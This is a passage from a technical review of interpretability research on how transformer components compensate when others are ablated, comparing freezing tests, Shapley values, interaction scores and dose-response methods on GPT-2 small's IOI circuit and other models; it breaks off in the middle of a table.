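repair by u = logit difference with the primary set ablated − logit difference with the primary set ablated and u frozen

In BACKUP, removing A leaves a logit of 1.5. Also freezing B at 0 lowers the logit to 0, so B's repair is 1.5. In EITHER-INPUT, b outputs 1 whether or not a is present, so freezing it changes nothing. Its repair is therefore 0, although its growth was 1. The freezing test detects only components that change their output, so it reveals preemption but not overdetermination.

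The two measures also give different results for erasure. When P is removed, N's output normally goes from −0.7 to 0. Freezing N at −0.7 lowers the metric by 0.7, so the test counts this change as repair, even though N's growth is negative. A researcher can separate these cases by using both measures, but shouldn't expect them to rank components in the same order.

On IOI, Gong and colleagues froze the top eight heads from several rankings and also ran two tests on whole sets of heads. The first test measures incompleteness for a single removal by comparing how much removing the name movers lowers the logit difference in the full model and in the circuit. In BACKUP, a circuit containing only A loses 2 when A is removed, while the full network loses 0.5, so the circuit's incompleteness is 1.5. Adding B to the circuit reduces its incompleteness to 0.

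The second test compares a model without the name movers and the eight selected heads to a model without the name movers and the documented backups. If the selected heads have the same role as the backups, the two models should behave alike.

| Heads selected by | Loss when frozen | Incompleteness when added | Distance from backup removal, logit difference | Distance from backup removal, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
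| Documented labels | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Size after removal only | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.46 |
| Co-activation | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 | 0.47 |
| AtP* | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 | 1.02 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.47 |

Freezing the heads chosen by growth caused a drop of 0.90, which is good evidence that they carry out repair. The comparison with random heads is less secure than it looks, because freezing random sets caused an average drop of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.37 over four seeds. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* uses a stricter control in its freezing test and freezes heads that barely responded to the damage.

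The AtP* selection contained none of the documented backups, yet freezing it lowered the logit difference by 1.36, more than freezing the growth selection did. A large part of the repair must therefore come from heads outside the documented set. The direct effects also support this. After the name movers were removed, the eight backups' combined direct effect on the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39.

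*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of a GPT-2 head that suppresses copied words, defines a component's share of self-repair as its gain in direct effect divided by the total gain. By that measure, the backups account for 1.11 of a total of 2.28 among the heads, or just under half. *Copy Suppression* found two kinds of head that repaired the loss of the name movers. Some had a negative effect on the answer that weakened, while others had contributed little and then began to help. Heads of the first kind, the negative name movers, could account for much of the rest, and growth is a poor measure for finding them.

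The incompleteness results are harder to interpret. The circuit without backups scored 0.47. Adding the documented backups lowered this to 0.30, adding the heads chosen by growth lowered it to 0.24, and adding the heads chosen by the cruder score, size after removal, lowered it to 0.18, the best result. But freezing the cruder score's heads made almost no difference, and removing them had quite different effects from removing the backups. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the model's response using the wrong heads. The test also covers only one removal, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers every subset of the circuit.

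The heads chosen by growth came closest to matching the effect of removing the documented backups, but the match is convincing only on KL. On the other measure, removing just the name movers causes a drop of 0.28, and removing the backups too increases the drop to 1.30, a difference of 1.02. Eight heads with no effect would therefore be at least 1.02 from the target on average, and the heads chosen by growth were only slightly closer, at 0.99.

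### Evidence beyond the documented backups

Only GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has documented labels for its backups, so Gong and colleagues used the freezing test in place of labels elsewhere. They compared growth with measured repair across all candidate heads for four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), using three prompt templates for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123 (95 percent confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). Even for the name movers, it was 0.204.

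These correlations include many heads that hardly respond, and the order of those heads may be mostly noise. The disagreements over overdetermination and erasure would also weaken the correlations. Growth may still be useful for choosing which heads to test, but a head's rank by growth is weak evidence of how much it contributes to the repair.

Gong and colleagues also tried the method on eight models from other families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They removed four induction heads from each model, along with the ten heads ranked highest by growth, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones. The damage was 6.70 times as large on average, or 3.55 times without Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it was 22.46 times as large.

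AtP* on the intact model achieved an average factor of 6.86, so this experiment doesn't show that measuring growth is necessary. Any heads whose removal hurts copying score well, whether or not they gained importance after the first four were removed. Beating random heads therefore shows that the selected heads matter for the task, but not that they are backups.

Such methods may also find less compensation in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed retrieval heads with a combined direct effect of about 0.8 logits from each of six Pythia models. Weaker copy suppression repaired part of the loss. The net response of the other heads offset about 80 percent of the remainder in the 410-million-parameter model, but only about 9 percent in the 12-billion-parameter one. Selected backup heads still helped at every size, so individual heads can compensate even when the net response is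 small.

### Searching again after removing a whole circuit

Another way to look for backups is to remove a circuit and repeat the search that found it. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task about living and non-living things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something inanimate, such as a storm. They measured the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things.

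One study ranked the connections in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters by averaging gradients over inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts. It kept enough of the top connections to restore at least 85 percent of the difference between the two prompts, then deleted this circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best new circuit restored no more than 0.04 percent of the difference in any model. When the study deleted only the top 20 connections, the new circuits restored between 1.6 and 5.6 percent.

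Punzo and colleagues conclude that there is no strong backup circuit, or at least none that this procedure can find. They acknowledge that a backup might be spread over too many connections, or might appear only with different data or a different search objective.

The second search may have added little to what a simple ablation had already shown. With only the top 20 connections ablated, the models retained between 1.4 and 5.6 percent of the difference, almost the same as the new circuits restored. Active backups would have kept the behaviour going during that ablation, as they do when GPT-2 small loses its name movers. The large drop is good evidence that nothing in these models automatically makes up for losing those 20 connections.

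Finding nothing in a second search is much weaker evidence that the first circuit contains no redundancy, because the deleted connections may include both a component and its backup. In EITHER-INPUT, averaging gradients credits both a and b, so both would be in the first circuit. Deleting that circuit would remove both, and the second search would find nothing even though either input can replace the other.

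A bottleneck could produce the same null result. Suppose we add a component M = s to BACKUP and let A and B read M instead of s. Removing M sets both A and B to 0, so a second search would find no backup, even though B still compensates if we remove only A. In the animacy study, the connection from the input to the first MLP was among the highest-scoring in each model. If later components all depend on that connection, cutting it would disable any backups along with the components they could replace.

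Removing the first MLP also stops GPT-2 small from doing IOI, a task with known backups. A more informative search for animacy backups would therefore remove only the later MLPs that write the preference to the logits.

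## How do Shapley values divide credit among redundant components?

Conditional co-ablation starts from a known primary set, but *Shapley values* don't require one. They treat the components as a team and give each one a share of the result, based on what it adds in every possible order of joining. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players.

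### The game and its rules

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe how the game applies to a neural network. The players are the components under study. A *coalition* is a set of players left active while the researcher ablates the rest. The payoff v(S) of a coalition S is the model's output with S active, minus its output with every player ablated.

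In BACKUP, A alone gives a logit of 2, B alone gives 1.5, and both together give 2. If we switch on A first, A adds 2 and B then adds nothing. If we switch on B first, B adds 1.5 and A then adds 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives A a Shapley value of 1.25 and B a value of 0.75.

With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, the members of S come before i and everyone else comes after. This is the only rule that meets four conditions:

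- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the full set.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Additivity: if the payoff is a sum of two payoffs, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

Additivity makes Shapley values convenient for language models, because a head's share of a logit difference is its share of the right answer's logit minus its share of the wrong answer's.

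Ordinary ablation measures what a player adds when it joins last. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this measurement can equal the Shapley value only if the player adds nothing to any smaller coalition. The Shapley value is an average in which this measurement has a weight of 1/n, so in a game among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the usual ablation result would count for 1/144 of a head's score.

### Equal shares for substitutes and partners

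With two players, a component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last. The table also includes Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure, in which P adds 1 and N cancels 0.7 of it. In EITHER-INPUT and BOTH-INPUTS, the players are a and b, and C responds to them as usual.

| Network | Component | Added first | Added last | Shapley value |
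|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| BACKUP | B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| EITHER-INPUT | a or b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | a or b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Erasure | P | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Erasure | N | 0 | −0.7 | −0.35 |

Shapley values give a nonzero score to every component that single ablation missed. Their sign also separates B, which could help, from N, which opposes the answer. But a and b each get 0.5 both in EITHER-INPUT, where they are perfect substitutes, and in BOTH-INPUTS, where each is useless without the other.

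The tie arises because a component's Shapley value is its separate ablation effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in (half of each pair's, a third of each trio's, and so on). In EITHER-INPUT, the separate effect is 0 and the interaction under joint ablation is +1, so each input gets 0 + ½ = ½. In BOTH-INPUTS, the separate effect is 1 and the interaction is −1, so each input gets 1 − ½ = ½.

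Equal sharing also fails to distinguish a component that produces the output in the intact network from one that would produce it only if the other were removed. B outputs 0 on both of BACKUP's inputs, yet it gets 0.75 of the 2 that A supplies. If B were a perfect substitute, with 2 in its formula instead of 1.5, the logit would be 2 with either component alone or with both. The symmetry condition would then force equal shares of 1. No rule based only on coalition payoffs could distinguish the two components in that case, because the payoffs don't show which one was active in the intact network.

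Each redundant component's Shapley value shrinks as the number of copies grows. Suppose C is capped at 1 and has n inputs, each of which outputs 1. An input adds something only if it joins first, so each gets 1/n. With ten copies, each gets 0.1. A researcher using a threshold of 0.2 would discard all ten and keep an unrelated component that supplies 0.25, even though the ten together account for a full logit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that we can define a whole group as a single player. The ten copies would then get the full 1 as a group, but we would have to know which components belong together.

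Shapley values also depend on which components along a chain we count as players. If we make C a player in EITHER-INPUT, C gets 2/3 while a and b drop to 1/6 each, because a now adds something only when C is already active and b is not. In BOTH-INPUTS, all three get 1/3. The networks haven't changed, but the shares must add up to the same total, so each extra player along a chain reduces the credit left for the others.

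### Estimating the values for a real model

A model with 144 heads has 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions, or about 2 × 10⁴³, so researchers estimate Shapley values by sampling. In *permutation sampling*, they remove the components one at a time in a random order and record how much each removal changes the payoff. They then average each component's changes over many orders. Each order requires about as many evaluations as there are components. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the error bounds on such estimates can be loose.

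In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) made the approach practical for image-recognition networks by concentrating samples where they were most needed. They used the scores to find neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities and neurons vulnerable to attacks.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, adapted the method to the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, an early multilingual transformer. They suspected that some heads specialise in certain languages and do harm in others. They trained the model on English examples of a task, then used its accuracy on 512 examples in a given language as the payoff. They removed a head by setting its output to zero. Shapley values suited them because a negative value identifies a harmful head, whereas the usual gradient scores measure only how much removing a head affects the model.

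They used two shortcuts. First, they stopped removing heads in each random order once fewer than half remained, which deliberately weights the estimate towards the nearly intact model. Second, they stopped sampling a head once a statistical bound showed that the head was probably not harmful. With the settings they chose, a head worth one percentage point of accuracy needs over 1,000 samples before this bound can exclude zero, even if every sample gives the same result.

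Stopping halfway through each removal order has a large effect on the estimates for redundant components. Suppose a and b are substitutes in a large network, and we average only the contributions we sampled. Removing a matters only if b has already been removed, which is true for a quarter of the sampled removals of a, so the estimate for a is 0.25 instead of 0.5. If a and b are partners, as in BOTH-INPUTS, removing a matters whenever b is still present, so the estimate is 0.75. Truncation therefore distinguishes substitutes from partners, but the estimates no longer add up to the payoff. It also makes dilution much worse, since each of ten interchangeable copies gets about 0.0002 instead of 0.1.

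The bias suits pruning, where what matters is how the model performs with a few heads missing. Held and Yang removed the heads whose values were reliably negative, without retraining the model. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this significantly improved accuracy in 12 of 15 languages. It did at least as well in every language as removing the same number of heads chosen by a gradient score. Removing four heads raised English accuracy from 84.1 to 85.1 percent. One head in layer 6 helped in Swahili but hurt in the other 14 languages.

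The largest gain was in labelling Chinese words by part of speech, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2 to 62.6 percent. Removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3 percent on average, so about two-fifths of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the same procedure to grammar in two other early models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained a classifier to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair and computed every head's value for each of 67 English constructions. They then grouped the constructions into ten clusters based on their lists of 144 head values. Related constructions tended to be in the same cluster. One cluster contained seven constructions about words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context, and one about irregular verbs.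 Removing just the ten highest-scoring heads for a construction considerably reduced accuracy. Neither pruning study shows which of the selected heads were substitutes for one another, because both tested them as a group.

### A game inside one attention head

With few enough players, nobody has to sample. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a single head's contribution among its query, key and value inputs. Each input comes from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, which makes eight coalitions. The query's share is

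φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)]

The payoff is how far the head's output points towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the name movers got most of their credit through their queries, and the S-inhibition heads through their keys.

The result for the name movers agrees with path patching, which had shown that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. The result for the S-inhibition heads is harder to accept, because Wang and colleagues found that these heads receive information about the repeated name through their values as well as their keys. The payoff also suits these heads poorly because, like the direct effect, it measures only how much a head pushes the output towards the answer. Efficiency guarantees that the three shares add up to the payoff, even when the payoff doesn't measure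 the head's function.

Saurez and colleagues use the Shapley shares as weights when they score connections between components. The resulting IOI circuits matched the full model's performance somewhat less closely than circuits from ordinary attribution patching (an average gap of 0.06 against 0.03). This comparison tests their whole procedure, so it is only weak evidence about the Shapley weights.

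### Coalitions the network never enters

A typical coalition is missing half of the players, and no ordinary input puts a language model in that state. In BACKUP, all of B's credit comes from the same artificial mixture of signals as in path patching. In GPT-2 small, removing eleven MLPs is enough to reverse the model's preference in IOI, so the values of many coalitions may reflect how a broken model behaves.

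The result also depends on what replaces the ablated components. If we use mean ablation in EITHER-INPUT, averaging over the clean and the corrupted input, each ablated input becomes 0.5. Their sum is 1 even when both are ablated, so C never changes. Both Shapley values therefore fall from 0.5 to 0, and the method misses the hidden substitutes it was supposed to reveal. In BOTH-INPUTS, the values fall only to 0.375.

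Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, answer this kind of objection by saying that they set out to measure what the model does under an intervention, so its behaviour in unusual states is part of the definition and not an estimation error. This is a fair answer to doubts about the accuracy of the numbers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a component does in normal use. Aghilar and colleagues also accept that no choice of replacement is uniquely correct. When they changed the replacement values on small synthetic datasets, their redundancy and synergy scores, described below, moved by about 0.1 on average. For comparison, the true synergy on the simplest of those datasets is 0.5.

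Another approach averages over sets of components without dividing a fixed total. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) removes sampled sets of heads from the intact model while freezing some of the later heads at their clean values. Freezing reveals A's full effect in BACKUP, and removing any sampled set that contains both a and b reveals their joint effect in EITHER-INPUT.

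On IOI, the backup name movers scored higher as a group than the name movers under ordinary removal, 0.74 against 0.14. With sampled sets and freezing, the name movers scored higher, 1.16 against 0.60. Unlike Shapley values, this method can rank an active component above a perfect backup. To reduce computation, Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a number for each head that controls how often it is sampled, favouring sets whose removal does the most damage. They then rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training, rather than scoring each head separately. The resulting scores order the heads by importance but do not divide a total among them.

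### Scoring pairs

If single scores cannot tell substitutes from partners, scores for pairs might. With two players, the usual pair score is

v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b)

This is −1 for EITHER-INPUT and +1 for BOTH-INPUTS, so it distinguishes them. It is −1.5 for BACKUP. The signs are the reverse of those for joint ablation because here we are adding components. People usually interpret a negative score as redundancy and a positive one as *synergy*, where components have more effect together than separately. Erasure is still an exception, with a score of −0.7 for P and N.

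With more than two players, the score for a pair depends on which others are active. The *Shapley interaction index* averages this score over the possible sets of other players, much as the Shapley value averages a single component's contribution. If C = min(1, a + b + c), the score for a and b is −1 when c is ablated and 0 when c is active, and the index is −0.5. Removing pairs from the intact network would show no interaction, because the third component is still active.

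Aghilar and colleagues prove that pair scores fail on a three-way XOR, a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three input bits are 1. If each ablated input is replaced with a random bit, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 unless all three inputs are active, so its average is ½. Activating one or two inputs leaves that average unchanged, and activating the third moves the output to either 0 or 1.

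Indices that keep each order of interaction separate therefore give every pair a score of zero. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair +¼ when the correct output is 1 and −¼ when it is 0, because its average includes cases where the third input is active. Someone using the standard reading would describe three completely interdependent components as redundant on half of the inputs.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and Aghilar and colleagues say that it is not a universal impossibility result. The indices that give zero for pairs give ±½ if we let them score trios, so they can capture the interaction. The misleading minus sign arises because the payoff is the model's output. If we instead use the reduction in squared error as the payoff, the index is +¼ on every input, which correctly indicates synergy.

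Their experiment with trained networks also overstates the contrast. They report that their scores recover up to 411 times as much of the interaction as pair indices do, but the values in the theorem would give a ratio of only 2 for the Shapley interaction index. The larger figure probably comes from averaging positive and negative scores over many inputs, which nearly cancel.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

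Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with three numbers per component. They measure how much a component reduces the loss when it joins each possible coalition, and call this its *gain*. Then

unique part = smallest gain in any coalition

redundant part = gain when it joins alone − smallest gain

synergistic part = largest gain − gain when it joins alone

The parts add up to the largest gain. Each input to the XOR gets 0, 0 and ½, so the whole contribution is synergistic. For the small networks, we can treat a rise in the logit as a fall in the loss:

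| Network | Component | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| BACKUP | B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| EITHER-INPUT | a or b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | a or b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Erasure | P | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Erasure | N | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Substitutes and partners now get different profiles, and substitutes no longer dilute each other's credit. In a network with ten interchangeable inputs, each would have a redundant part of 1.

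The split also handles a component with two roles. In C = xy + min(1, x + z), the interactions of x with y and with z cancelled out, so comparing removal with restoration made x look purely additive. The gain from x is 1 when it joins alone, 2 when y is active, 0 when z is active and 1 when both are. Its three parts are therefore 0, 1 and 1, which correctly shows that x has both a substitute, z, and a partner, y.

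Using the gain alone as the reference point causes a different error. Suppose the logit is min(1, a + b) × c. Inputs a and b are perfect substitutes, but neither has any effect without c. The gain from a is 0 when it joins alone, 1 when only c is active, and 0 when b and c are both active. Its parts are 0, 0 and 1, so the dependence on c entirely hides the redundancy with b.

### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

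Aghilar and colleagues applied the split to ten heads from five of the seven groups in the IOI circuit. They used mean ablation and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 coalitions on each of five samples of 30 prompts. The whole run took about 21 minutes on one CPU. The table shows six of the ten heads.

| Head | Group | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
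| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Head 9.9 has no effect alone, although restoring it to a corrupted run had a larger effect than restoring any other head. Restoration inserts an output that 9.9 computed with the whole circuit intact, whereas in the coalition game 9.9 recomputes its output from the input that the other heads produce. Without the four S-inhibition heads, little in that input makes it favor "Mary" over "John".

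A head's gain alone is what it adds when the other nine are ablated, whereas most patching experiments start from the intact model. Aghilar and colleagues therefore go too far when they equate the gain alone with activation patching and conclude that patching nearly misses heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, removing 4.11 from the intact model had the seventh-largest effect of all 144 heads.

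The redundant part also probably doesn't measure redundancy in the sense used for joint ablation. A perfect substitute can reduce a component's gain only to zero, so a negative gain means that the component does harm in some coalition. For head 9.6, at most 0.153 of its redundant part of 1.368 could come from substitutes, and the rest is harm. For 9.9 and 10.0, all of it is harm. Like component a in the network with c, these two heads depend on others to be useful at all, so any substitution between them would be hidden in the synergistic part.

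The scores for pairs are closer to joint ablation. Aghilar and colleagues define the synergy of a pair of heads as its most positive interaction in any coalition of the other heads, and its redundancy as the size of its most negative interaction. They also ran the analysis on 26 heads. The table gives averages for several combinations.

| Pair | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
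|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The paper describes pairs with the same role as mostly redundant, but its ten-head results show the opposite for both name movers and S-inhibition heads, and its 26-head results are close to a tie. Two other findings are more convincing. Induction and S-inhibition heads are strongly synergistic, which agrees with the joint ablations in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and with the known circuit, where one group feeds the other. The duplicate-token head 3.0 and the induction head 5.5 are redundant in the ten-head game, as we would expect, since both carry the same information about a repeated name.

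In the larger run, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads look far more redundant than any of these pairs, with synergy minus redundancy averaging −0.877. As with joint ablation, this reflects the negative name movers' dependence on the S-inhibition heads rather than substitution. The negative name movers also have the largest redundant parts of any head, 3.07 for 10.7 and 2.70 for 11.10. Most of that is again harm below zero.

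The documented backups hardly appear in these results. The ten-head game contains none of them, so it cannot show the redundancy IOI is best known for, although the paper's introduction says that the method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs. The larger game leaves out three of the eight backups (9.7, 10.2 and 11.9) and counts 10.10 as a name mover. The other four have redundant parts between 0.02 and 0.19. The larger game has 67 million possible coalitions, so the run almost certainly covered only a sample of them. Missing coalitions can make the smallest gain look too large and the largest gain too small, so the redundant and synergistic parts may both be underestimates.

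## Is compensation a response to damage or an opposition already present?

In several of these measurements, the negative name movers looked redundant with other heads, although they only push less hard against the right answer once the name movers are removed. This suggests a second explanation for compensation. In the first, backups lie dormant until damage to an earlier component activates them, as happens with B in BACKUP. In the second, later components already oppose the earlier component's signal in the intact model, and ablating that component only reduces their opposition. This fits N in Rushing and Nanda's example, which cancels 0.7 of the 1 that P supplies.

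### A head that suppresses copying

*The Hydra Effect* had already reported late MLPs that lower the favoured token's logit in an intact model. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues gave the first detailed account of a component that does this, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 then attends back to the "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

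McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary's tokens, predicting a token drew the head's attention to that token more than to any other. For 84.7 percent, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except these two steps, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. The head also reduces the model's prediction loss on such text, so it is useful even when nothing in the model is damaged.

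On IOI, the two negative name movers suppress the name movers' prediction of "Mary", so they have less to suppress when the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair among later heads, measured by gains in direct effect, to these two heads.

The backup heads' contribution grew for a different reason. When the name movers predict a name, the backups attend to that name less, and the negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the backups copy the name more and the negative heads suppress it less. The name movers therefore keep the backups from copying as much, similar to how A keeps B at 0.

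The prediction itself doesn't seem to suppress the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' and head 10.7's output that points towards the right name, and passed the result to later heads' queries. Most backup heads barely responded, so they must depend on something else in the earlier heads' output.

Rushing and Nanda suggest an *iterative inference* hypothesis, in which several heads can do the same job. The earliest one does it and writes a signal that the job is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. In support, they found that backup name movers begin moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups also move names in some ordinary text, although they normally don't on IOI. The hypothesis remains speculative, and they note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this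 way.

### Varying the dose

An ordinary ablation measures a later component only twice, before and after, so it cannot show whether the component responded gradually or switched on at some threshold. In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of the intervention.

They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute, and they kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. Their metric, the *verdict margin*, is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that had a large effect on the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement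 cut the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

They measure the strength of an intervention on the core as

dose = (inserted activation − midpoint) / (half of clean activation minus partner activation)

where the midpoint is halfway between the activations on the two statements. Suppose a core neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2 and the divisor is 1. On the true statement, an activation of 3 is a dose of +1 (the clean value), 2 is a dose of 0, and 1 is a dose of −1 (the counterfactual value). At a dose of 0, the neuron outputs the same on both statements and so carries no information about which one the model is reading.

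To measure a later component at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. Run the model on the original statement with the core held at that dose, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run it on the partner statement with the core at the same dose, calculated from the partner's own clean value. At a dose of 0.5, the example neuron would be at 2.5 on the true statement and 1.5 on the false one. Save the later component's activation.
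3. Repeat the first run with the saved activation in place of the later component's own. The fall in the margin is the component's contribution at that dose.

A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their proposed law is

contribution = constant + slope × dose

The slope measures how the component responds to the core, and the constant covers what the component contributes by other routes. The paper calls a component with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

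### Nearly straight lines in four models

Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidates from the weights alone, looking for components that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were single directions within an attention head or MLP. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

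Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in new measurements at +½ and −½, depending on the model. This required separate constants for true and false statements. With a single constant, the lines for Mistral predicted worse than each component's own average would have.

These results are evidence against a sharp switch between the tested doses, but they don't establish that the response is linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error on the new measurements. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test gives no reason to prefer a line over other smooth curves. Most responses level off at doses beyond −1.

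One Gemma neuron lowered the combined margin for a statement and its partner by 2.1 in the intact model, but raised it by 1.1 when the core's dose was −1. The effect can change sign without the neuron acquiring a new function, because at a negative dose the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a neuron that opposes the core supports the right one. Replacing the neuron's activation at that dose removed 31 percent of the remaining margin on true statements, while the same test on Llama's featured counterweight removed only 1.7 percent.

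Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. However, the alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates with the component's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope.

In the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, the final normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the change, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for ablated heads. The results are compatible because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, as deleting one often does.

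### Why zero, mean and resample ablation give different amounts of repair

Every ablation of the core inserts some activation, so it also delivers a dose. The table uses the example neuron, which outputs 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and a hypothetical later counterweight. The counterweight's direct contribution to the right verdict falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in dose, and its measured repair is how much that contribution rises when the core is ablated.

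| Ablation of the core | Value inserted | Dose, true statement | Repair, true statement | Dose, false statement | Repair, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resample from the true statement | 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Resample from the false statement | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, but its measured repair ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The type of ablation doesn't determine the dose, which depends on the activations for each pair of prompts.

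Mean ablation over balanced prompts gives an average dose of 0, but the dose for one pair can be large when its two clean activations are close together, because the divisor is then small. On the true-or-false task, the dose reached an absolute value of 5.1. On IOI, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that mean-ablating name mover 9.6 gives a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 percent for 9.9. Resampling from a balanced set of task prompts gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1 with about equal probability. Resampling from unrelated text gives the dose that corresponds to the neuron's usual activation in that text.

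This may explain some of the variation between tokens that led Rushing and Nanda to doubt that self-repair has a single mechanism, but it explains less about differences between averages. Each row of the table averages to a repair of 0.5, because inserting the same value into both statements produces doses of equal size and opposite sign. Ahmad and colleagues derive the same cancellation in an appendix. The three methods should therefore agree on average if the prompts are balanced and the response is linear. They can disagree if the prompts are all of one kind, or if some doses fall where the response levels off, which is a particular risk with zero ablation.

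### A dormant backup can follow the same law

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model, and they describe that coupling as opposition. A straight line with a negative slope is not enough to show opposition. In BACKUP, A is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so A equals 1 + dose. On the clean input,

B = 1.5 × (1 − A/2) = 0.75 − 0.75 × dose

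B is 0 on the corrupted input whatever value A has, so this is also its contribution under the nested intervention. In the erasure example, N's contribution is −0.7 × dose.

| Dose of the earlier component | Contribution of B (backup) | Contribution of N (erasure) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0 | −0.7 |
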